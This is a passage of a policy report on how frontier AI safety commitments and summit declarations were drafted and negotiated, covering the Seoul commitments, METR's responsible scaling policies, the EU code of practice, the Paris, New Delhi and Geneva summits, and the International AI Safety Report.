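AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The company would use it to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

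Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, which weakens what looks like a strong promise. The governments of the countries where the companies are headquartered give input "as appropriate". According to the UK government, the ministers in Seoul hoped to prepare proposals for shared thresholds with companies, civil society and academics. No shared thresholds were ready by the companies' deadline. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

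### Where the wording came from

No government or company has publicly claimed to have drafted the commitments. British officials, including Henry de Zoete, probably played a large part in writing the text. Its definition of frontier AI closely follows the Bletchley Declaration's but leaves out the words on narrow systems.

The central idea is older and came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that was called ARC Evals when it worked for the UK taskforce. According to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), by METR's policy director Chris Painter, METR worked out the approach in early 2023 with advice from Paul Christiano and others. A developer would state in advance which dangerous capabilities it was not ready to handle, test for them, and stop if it found them before it had suitable protections.

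Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out five things a good policy should contain. By the Bletchley summit, the British government had taken up the idea under the name "Responsible Capability Scaling", and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed this and called on all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI published its own policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so four days before the Seoul summit.

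All five of METR's components have a counterpart in the Seoul text:

| METR, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Limits: capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue | Thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable |
| Protections needed to contain the risks | Mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds |
| Evaluation procedures that give early warning | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
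| Response: readiness to pause development | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
| Accountability, including criticism by third parties | Public transparency, with exceptions for some sensitive information |

The match is close, and Painter describes the Seoul commitments as "a very similar set of ideas". He has an interest in saying so, but the dates support his claim. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, also traces the commitments to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without the drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell whether METR's ideas reached the text directly or came through either the companies or British officials.

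The negotiators loosened METR's idea. METR tied its limits to capabilities, which a tester can measure at least roughly, but the Seoul commitments also let companies base thresholds on estimates of risk, existing safeguards or how people would use the model. METR wanted third parties to have opportunities to criticise each policy, whereas the Seoul signatories only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved. METR had also said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

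### How far companies kept their word

Many companies missed the February 2025 deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. The other eight included all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Some of the eight had published more limited documents. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had a framework for on-device AI.

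Some of the published frameworks do not meet the commitments that companies made in Seoul. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks it covers. The exceptions are those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Cohere's framework also lacks capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment.

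METR came up with the idea for these policies, advises many of the companies that write them, and keeps the best-known index of them. It therefore has a reason to present the policies as a success, although its comparison quotes the documents, which makes it easy to check.

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI (2025). It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with methods already in use.

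Scores were particularly low on the central promise of Seoul, defining how much risk a company would tolerate. Every company got less than 25%, and many used words like "severe" without saying how they would be measured. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions without a clear justification. These percentages depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI's own staff helped develop, and they reflect what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. But vague wording is a problem under any standard, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise.

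Companies may keep promises better when an organisation helps them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the earlier American commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The members were also among the largest and richest developers, so the association may explain little of the difference.

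### More promises in 2026

Governments have kept asking companies for similar commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, agreeing to internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

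All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, which covered internal accountability and asked them to consider outside evaluations. In December the White House set deadlines of the end of 2026 for internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and the end of January 2027 for internal controls and independent review committees. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the penalty for missing these deadlines, if there is one, is unknown. Still, tasks with deadlines are easier to check than most of what the companies promised in Seoul.

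The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, began with King Charles, who has no power to make government policy. In September he invited AI companies to a house in Scotland to discuss shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that hosts international discussions, then ran further confidential talks, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). LaCasse credits the foundation with the drafting. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the principles. They also helped develop the text, which does not prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

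### The EU code and its independent chairs

Independent experts, most of them academics, drafted the EU's code of practice. Such experts rarely draft the text in AI negotiations, so this report includes the code even though it is not an agreement between states.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The duties are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The act describes these duties only broadly, and the code fills in the detail. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the law, while those that refuse to sign have to show this in some other way.

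The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, called for participants in July 2024. Anyone who wanted to chair a working group had to show expertise and independence, and the office also considered the balance of countries and of men and women. At the end of September it named thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in four groups:

| Working group | Chairs |
|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor |
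| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna |
| Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio |
| Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, then at Stanford University |

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting, including companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in online working group meetings. The law set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the final version came out on 10 July. Member states followed the work through a board of national representatives, which, along with the Commission, endorsed the code on 1 August.

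The AI Office invited companies that make general-purpose models to extra workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that these companies would have to apply the code. It promised to share the minutes with the other participants. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Sharing the minutes was a partial remedy, because a civil society group could learn what a company had asked for but could not respond during the workshop.

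### How one rule changed between drafts

Companies openly opposed the rule on outside testing, which changed over successive drafts. The first draft called for independent experts to assess models throughout their life, "as appropriate". By the third draft, the chairs had made an external assessment mandatory before release, with exceptions. The final code requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the company's own staff. It makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

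Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised the demand for third-party testing in early 2025, and the industry association CCIA Europe complained that the third draft still contained it. The requirement stayed, but the chairs wrote exceptions into the text. No public record shows whose comments persuaded them. The second exception could matter a great deal, since few organisations can test a frontier model.

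The list of risks changed more. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that this made protection of fundamental rights optional.

The final version is a compromise. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but only four risks always require a full assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The shorter list is weak evidence of company influence because, although it saves companies work, it also suits safety researchers who care most about catastrophes.

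The code is stricter than the Seoul text on thresholds. According to the extracts that METR reproduces, companies must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. These conditions bring the rule closer to METR's 2023 proposal.

### Who signed the code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

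Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The American government had also put pressure on the Commission through its mission to the EU, which wrote in April 2025 to object to the draft.

Meta's refusal to sign shows how the code differs from the Seoul commitments. A company that leaves a voluntary commitment loses only some reputation. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and under the act's original timetable the Commission could fine companies for breaches from August 2026. Because refusing to sign could embarrass the Commission but not exempt a company from the act, the chairs were able to keep rules that the companies disliked.

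### Do companies write their own rules?

Sunak said at Bletchley that governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework", as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Six months later, his government announced the Seoul commitments, under which companies write the framework, choose the thresholds and decide whether they have crossed them. His objection largely holds for these commitments. It is weaker for the EU code because companies neither drafted the text nor could veto it, though they had better access to the drafters.

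The usual reply is that only the companies understand their systems. Trump told reporters a version of this in September 2026, saying it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models, according to Duball. Developers do know things nobody else does, such as what an unreleased model can do and what a safeguard would cost. Rule-makers need to hear about problems like the one Painter mentioned, where a company thought it might have to take its entire staff of about 30 off research to meet a proposed security standard.

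But the knowledge is more widely spread than the reply suggests. Painter said that companies ask METR, a nonprofit, which tests they should use for dangerous capabilities. Clifford told MPs that private companies could not adequately test for some national security risks because they did not know enough about the most extreme threats. When only a company has the relevant knowledge, a government can require it to disclose what it knows. Governments have good reason to consult companies, but expertise is a poor reason to let companies choose their own limits.

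### The comparison with tobacco

International law on tobacco is much stricter about industry involvement. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines the parties agreed in 2008, governments should meet the industry only when strictly necessary, and openly. They should not accept a voluntary code drafted by the industry in place of enforceable rules, or put industry employees on their delegations to the treaty's meetings.

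Under such rules, governments could not have treated the Seoul commitments as an alternative to regulation, and the private workshops for model providers would have been hard to justify. However, the guidelines are based on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, and doctors could show this without the manufacturers' help. AI has large benefits, and in 2023 governments could not test the most advanced closed models without their developers' cooperation, so a ban on partnership would have left the UK's institute with little to test before release.

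Some of the tobacco rules would still work for AI. A government can publish its meetings with developers, require its negotiators and advisers to declare their investments, and refuse to accept a promise in place of a law. The EU did some of this through its independence test for chairs and the minutes of its workshops. The Seoul commitments have no comparable public record of who met whom.

### The companies' own diplomats

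The tobacco guidelines also say that officials should tell their institutions if they intend to leave government for a job in the industry. Similar moves are common in AI. Casper Klynge, Denmark's first tech ambassador, left for Microsoft in 2020. In October 2025 Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, which had both sent representatives to his closed session at Bletchley. He said he would give the money to charity, and the body that then vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for the companies.

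Large developers now have senior staff whose main job is dealing with governments. In August 2026, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, its most senior post of this kind. Cuéllar was previously a justice of the California Supreme Court and head of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages relations with the American government while the company is on a Pentagon blacklist and in disputes over export controls, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026).

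Cuéllar had also worked on frontier AI for a government, as one of three leaders of an expert group that advised California's governor in 2025. Shortly afterward, the state passed a law requiring large developers, including Anthropic, to publish safety frameworks. His experience makes him useful to the company, and officials may find him easier to deal with than someone who has never written public policy.

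Cuéllar's position as a company diplomat is in some ways simpler than a government negotiator's because he answers to one employer instead of several ministries. But he cannot promise what a government will do, and his superiors often negotiate in person. The White House commitment of September 2026 followed a meeting between Trump and the companies' chief executives, and company heads have also spoken at the United Nations Security Council.

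## The Paris and New Delhi summits: a president's envoy and a government ministry

France hosted the summit after Seoul, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India hosted the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026. President Emmanuel Macron put a personal envoy from outside government in charge of the Paris summit. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ran the preparations for New Delhi with its own minister and civil servants. Both hosts moved the agenda away from the catastrophic risks that had dominated at Bletchley.

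### Anne Bouverot and her team

In early 2024, Anne Bouverot was co-chair of a national commission and was finishing a report on France's AI strategy when one of Macron's aides called to offer her the unpaid post of special envoy. She had earned a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s and then worked for more than 20 years at the telecommunications company Orange. Later she ran the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and Morpho, which made fingerprint and face recognition systems. She considered the GSMA job partly diplomatic because it involved getting competitors to agree on common standards.

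Like Clifford, Bouverot was a business figure whose authority came from a leader's trust. But she had about a year to prepare, compared with his ten weeks, and she kept the job after the summit. Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, a 2026 speaker biography, still lists her as the president's special envoy and also as an adviser to companies.

Five other envoys worked under her, each in charge of one theme. They coordinated "contact groups" of officials and outsiders that began meeting in summer 2024, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. India co-chaired the summit and had members in all five groups. Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry co-chaired the group on global governance. Singh and Verdier reported in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that this group met for seven months.

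The table shows who took part in each group and what the leaders' final statement contains on its theme.

| Theme | Envoy | Participants | In the leaders' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people | A platform and incubator for public-interest projects |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions, companies and academia | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
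| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations, for the work on sustainability | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, about 50 civil society groups and about 30 companies | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and further work on transparency and reliable information |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups | Support for better coordination between existing efforts |

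Verdier was already France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Poupard had run the national cybersecurity agency, so Macron had put people with government experience in charge of the two themes closest to international security. Varza and Tisné came from organisations with a stake in the results. Varza directed Station F, the Paris start-up campus that hosted the summit's business day. Tisné led the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic body backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. His group's main project became a new foundation, Current AI, which started with about $400 million in pledges from the French government, foundations and companies such as Google. Although none of this was hidden, Tisné became chair of an organisation that he had helped design on Macron's behalf and that his own employer helped fund.

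### From safety to "action"

The French had settled on the new name by July 2024, when Bouverot discussed the "AI Action Summit" on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). The think tank CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets "action" to mean the adoption of AI, and describes Macron's intended message as optimism and opportunity. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; AI that does less damage to the environment; and effective global governance that includes more countries.

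Safety became part of one of five themes. The trust group dealt with cybersecurity, malicious use and information manipulation, but the agenda did not include the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was no evidence of that risk, and she thought science fiction had been influencing the debate at the time of Bletchley. She repeated the point at the opening ceremony, calling for a move "from science fiction to the real world", as reported in China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025).

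France also had commercial reasons to broaden the agenda beyond safety. The French AI company Mistral and the French government had both lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* links the broader agenda to France's wish for more technological independence. The official press kit has a chapter promoting France to AI investors, including several paragraphs on the price and carbon content of French nuclear electricity for data centres.

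### How the Paris statement was negotiated

France has not published the drafts of the leaders' text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. A steering committee brought together representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions, as well as academics, companies and civil society. It met five times, but its job was to give the five groups general direction. The best evidence of how the text was finished comes from the European Union, whose 27 members had to agree before the EU could endorse the statement.

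On 4 February, six days before the summit, the Council's secretariat sent the statement to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels and proposed a written procedure, in which governments reply in writing instead of meeting (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The procedure opened on 5 February. The secretariat extended it twice, which suggests that at least one government needed more time, and closed it the next evening with every delegation in favour (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). On 7 February the delegations received the final version, which differed only by a slight change to the title (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

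The EU went to this trouble over a non-binding text because the European Commission cannot commit the EU to one alone. In 2016 the EU's top court ruled that the Commission needed the Council's approval before signing a non-binding agreement with Switzerland. So Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who attended in person, had less freedom than a prime minister to accept a late change.

The timing also made it hard to accommodate the United States. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, after the working groups had done most of their work. Any American officials involved before then had been acting on the Biden administration's instructions. The new government had about two weeks to form a view before the text went to the EU's members. Any substantial concession after 6 February would have required France to go back to all 27 members.

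The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, reads like a text meant for a very wide group. Its support for open models, for example, is conditional on their complying with "countries frameworks". The governments praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but added no new ones. The statement also contains none of the shared thresholds that ministers in Seoul had agreed to work on.

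### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

Business Standard counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union among the signatories. The total later reached 64, including China, Australia and the Vatican, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders on 11 February, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. He argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised European rules in particular. Washington gave no detailed explanation for its refusal to sign the statement, so his speech is the best guide to its reasons. But opposition to regulation does not fully explain the refusal, because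 the statement imposed none. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the statement's title would have been awkward for an administration that was dismantling diversity and climate programmes at home, though Vance did not give that as a reason.

Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in his place. The UK gave a more specific explanation through a government spokesperson, who said that it agreed with much of the text but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Starmer's office denied that he was following the United States.

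Some evidence supports the British account. The UK joined other initiatives in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and three days after the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But a year later the UK endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no more specific about national security. This time the United States had endorsed it too. The British objection may have been sincere, but the government evidently did not apply it to every text.

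It would have been hard to prevent both refusals with the same amendment, because Vance wanted governments to worry less about AI while the British spokesperson wanted them to say more about its dangers. China signed without difficulty. It had sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special representative, who was far more senior than the vice minister who had attended Bletchley. Around the same time, a new Chinese network of AI safety organisations introduced itself to foreign experts.

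### What outsiders did in Paris

Bouverot involved far more people than Clifford had. The contact groups had more than 700 members, and over 500 organisations attended five civil society meetings. Several institutions, including the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, organised a citizens' consultation that drew several thousand contributions. Another nonprofit, the Paris Peace Forum, ran a call for projects and helped choose 50 to present at the summit.

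These numbers are impressive, but they measure access rather than influence. Some of the groups' ideas clearly reached the leaders' statement. The observatories on work, for instance, appear in both the AI Action Summit press kit and the final text. It is harder to say whose ideas they were, because a group of 200 people produces many suggestions, and the envoys and the steering committee decided which to take further. The governance group's report came out in the names of Singh and Verdier, so it did not commit the 29 states that took part.

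Proposals for stronger safety commitments did worse. Before the summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, had suggested that countries receiving help with AI could promise in return to follow good safety practices. He also wanted more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments and better ways to make all signatories keep them. The statement includes none of these proposals. Bouverot had said that companies had already made many commitments and that the task was to make them compatible with each other and with existing regulation. The summit received Bengio's scientific report on AI safety, but the governments' conclusions did not share its emphasis.

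### India's ministry takes over

India had learned how the summits worked by co-chairing the one in Paris. Singh, a senior official in the electronics and IT ministry who ran the government's IndiaAI programme, provided continuity between the two summits. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was the public face of the New Delhi summit, and S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, oversaw the work. Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the leaders.

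A ministry has some advantages over an envoy. Its staff stay in place after the summit, it already has a budget, and it can carry out at home what it has promised abroad. It is also responsible for promoting the country's technology industry, which showed in New Delhi. Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success" and said that India had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*.

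The ministry organised the preparations around seven working groups, which it called chakras. They covered skills, social inclusion, trust and safety, efficient and resilient systems, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. One meeting took place in Chennai on 10 January 2026, about five weeks before the summit. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* describes the groups as bringing together governments, international organisations and experts to identify challenges and share good practices.

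Two foreign governments co-chaired each group with India, generally one from a richer country and one from a developing country. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reportedly chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. It is unclear how India chose among the interested countries. The pairing suited India's presentation of the summit as the first in the global south, and it gave countries like Brazil a role in the preparations that they had not had at Bletchley.

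### Who came to New Delhi

The Indian government expected 15 to 20 heads of government, more than 50 ministers and over 40 chief executives, according to a briefing from its press office, PIB.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit. He was less senior than Vance but knew the subject better, having worked on technology policy in Trump's first term and then at the AI company Scale AI. The UK sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, represented the EU, and Macron represented France. The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, and it is unclear who led China's delegation.

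### What the New Delhi declaration contains

The declaration is dated 19 February, but India extended the summit by a day and announced the adoption only on 21 February. The number of endorsements grew during that time and afterwards. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that the first published list had 86 countries and two international organisations. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, noted that it included the United States, China, the EU and the UK. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian government information service Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91.

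The wording helps explain why Kratsios could reject global governance and still endorse the text, which conflicted little with what Vance had said in Paris. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the principles are voluntary. The governments also affirmed their respect for national sovereignty. On safety, they favoured industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation.

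The declaration contains almost nothing about frontier risks. The participants agreed that people need secure and trustworthy AI to benefit from the technology, and that it remained important to understand the security aspects better. They did not mention loss of human control or AI-assisted biological weapons, and did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. Ministers in Seoul had described in some detail what would make a model dangerous. Many of the same governments endorsed this declaration less than two years later, although it contains no reference to that discussion.

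The New Delhi working groups had a clearer effect on the declaration than their counterparts in Paris, since it names several of their products. The safety group contributed a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practices. Other groups produced a charter on spreading access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. The governments mostly "took note" of these, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without approving it. Experts could therefore get a project into the text fairly easily if it imposed no obligations.

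India also asked companies for promises, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined Indian firms in making the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share anonymised data on how people use their systems, which could help governments study the effects on jobs, and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. The testing promise has some value for safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. The companies did not add to what they had said in Seoul about stopping development if they could not control a severe risk.

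Some company heads went further than the governments. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the summit that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate on AI. The declaration does not mention the idea. Companies can get what they want when they ask governments to leave them alone, but an international inspectorate needs a government to take up the proposal, and the American delegation had come to oppose such a body.

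### Did the hosts push safety aside?

Critics of the Paris summit included some of the field's best-known scientists. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said beforehand that people worried about safety felt the French had downgraded the issue. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought France was turning a safety summit into a trade fair for its own industry. After the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "missed opportunity".

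Not everyone objected to the change. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended the Bletchley summit, thought its emphasis on existential risk was a problem. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* welcomed New Delhi's shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits.

In their defence, the hosts said that most of the world had other priorities. According to the French organisers, only seven countries had taken part in all the main international AI initiatives before Paris, and 119 had taken part in none. A government with few data centres and hardly any AI engineers has good reason to ask for those first. Bouverot accepted that the summit could not solve everything and said she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

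Later evidence from the United Nations partly supports this defence. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. The other groups included civil society, academics and companies, and most of them put safety first. France and India had therefore judged governments' priorities correctly, but their claim to have consulted widely makes the weak safety language harder to justify, since the people they consulted probably cared more about safety than the governments did.

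A ranking also does not show that governments wanted to leave safety out. France and India could have kept a paragraph on frontier risks next to their new themes, as the Bletchley negotiators had combined the two, though the United States might then not have endorsed the New Delhi text. Governments' priorities can also change quickly. Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing only seven months after the New Delhi summit.

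### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its president, Guy Parmelin, offered to host while in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

The Swiss arrangement combines features of the French and Indian ones. On 12 August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the 2027 Geneva summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Gianotti is a particle physicist who led CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her career has not been in AI, but at CERN she dealt constantly with the governments that fund the laboratory. She has overall responsibility for coordination, while the department in charge of communications leads preparations with the foreign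 and economics departments.

Two experienced officials were working on the summit before she arrived. Thomas Schneider is vice-director of the communications office, BAKOM, and Markus Reubi is the foreign department's project lead, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. In April they moderated a discussion with about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society. The foundation ICT4Peace and the conference organiser GenAI Zürich hosted it and wrote up the findings for Swiss planners in *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). These nonprofits were summarising what outsiders wanted four months before the government announced its priorities. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes another workshop, where regional groups discussed how to pay for wider participation and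 what would make governments and companies keep their commitments.

The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of its two priorities covers both prosperity and the safe use of AI. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the agenda as open enough to include new developments. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. Gianotti's published tasks include shaping the summit's focus and encouraging new initiatives, but the government did not say who would negotiate a declaration. Schneider and Reubi are the most likely candidates because they have diplomatic experience and their departments would have to approve the text.

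## The International AI Safety Report: scientists nominated by governments

Each summit host has changed the agenda, but before every summit since Bletchley, the host has received a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. It covers what the most capable AI systems can do, what could go wrong and what might prevent it. Independent researchers write the report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and governments nominate the experts who advise him.

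### The decision at Bletchley

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the mandate. The authors would summarise existing research instead of producing their own, publish before the next summit, and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work and promised to run the secretariat.

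Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that warned of AI's risks and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Matt Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the UK wanted Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and was willing to finish a report in six months.

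Clifford also said that each country would nominate an expert, and that the UK had asked that these "not be people with big commercial interests". He expected most of them to be academics from outside government, which he thought would let all 28 countries take part as equals. He said the nominees would supply the scientific expertise, and a small secretariat would "physically type the report". The rules the UK published three months later gave the nominees a much smaller role than he had described.

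### Who writes, who comments and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. The table combines these rules with the practice in later editions.

| Group | Who chooses the members | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The UK government | Decide the scope, the writers and the final text |
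| Writing group | The chair | Draft the report |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Guide the writers and review drafts |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Each government or international organisation nominates one person | Comment on drafts and have a differing view printed |
| Companies and civil society groups | No published selection rule | Comment on a draft |
| Secretariat | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal | Collect the panel's comments, coordinate edits and advise the chair on the choice of writers |

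The panel meets at least twice for each report. If its members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. A nominee who still objects can have the objection printed as a footnote or in an appendix, but cannot veto any sentence.

One nominee used that right in the interim report of May 2024. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland thought the tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers believing that nothing they did would help. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The two full editions have no such appendix. Bengio may have satisfied the panel, or unhappy members may have complained in private instead.

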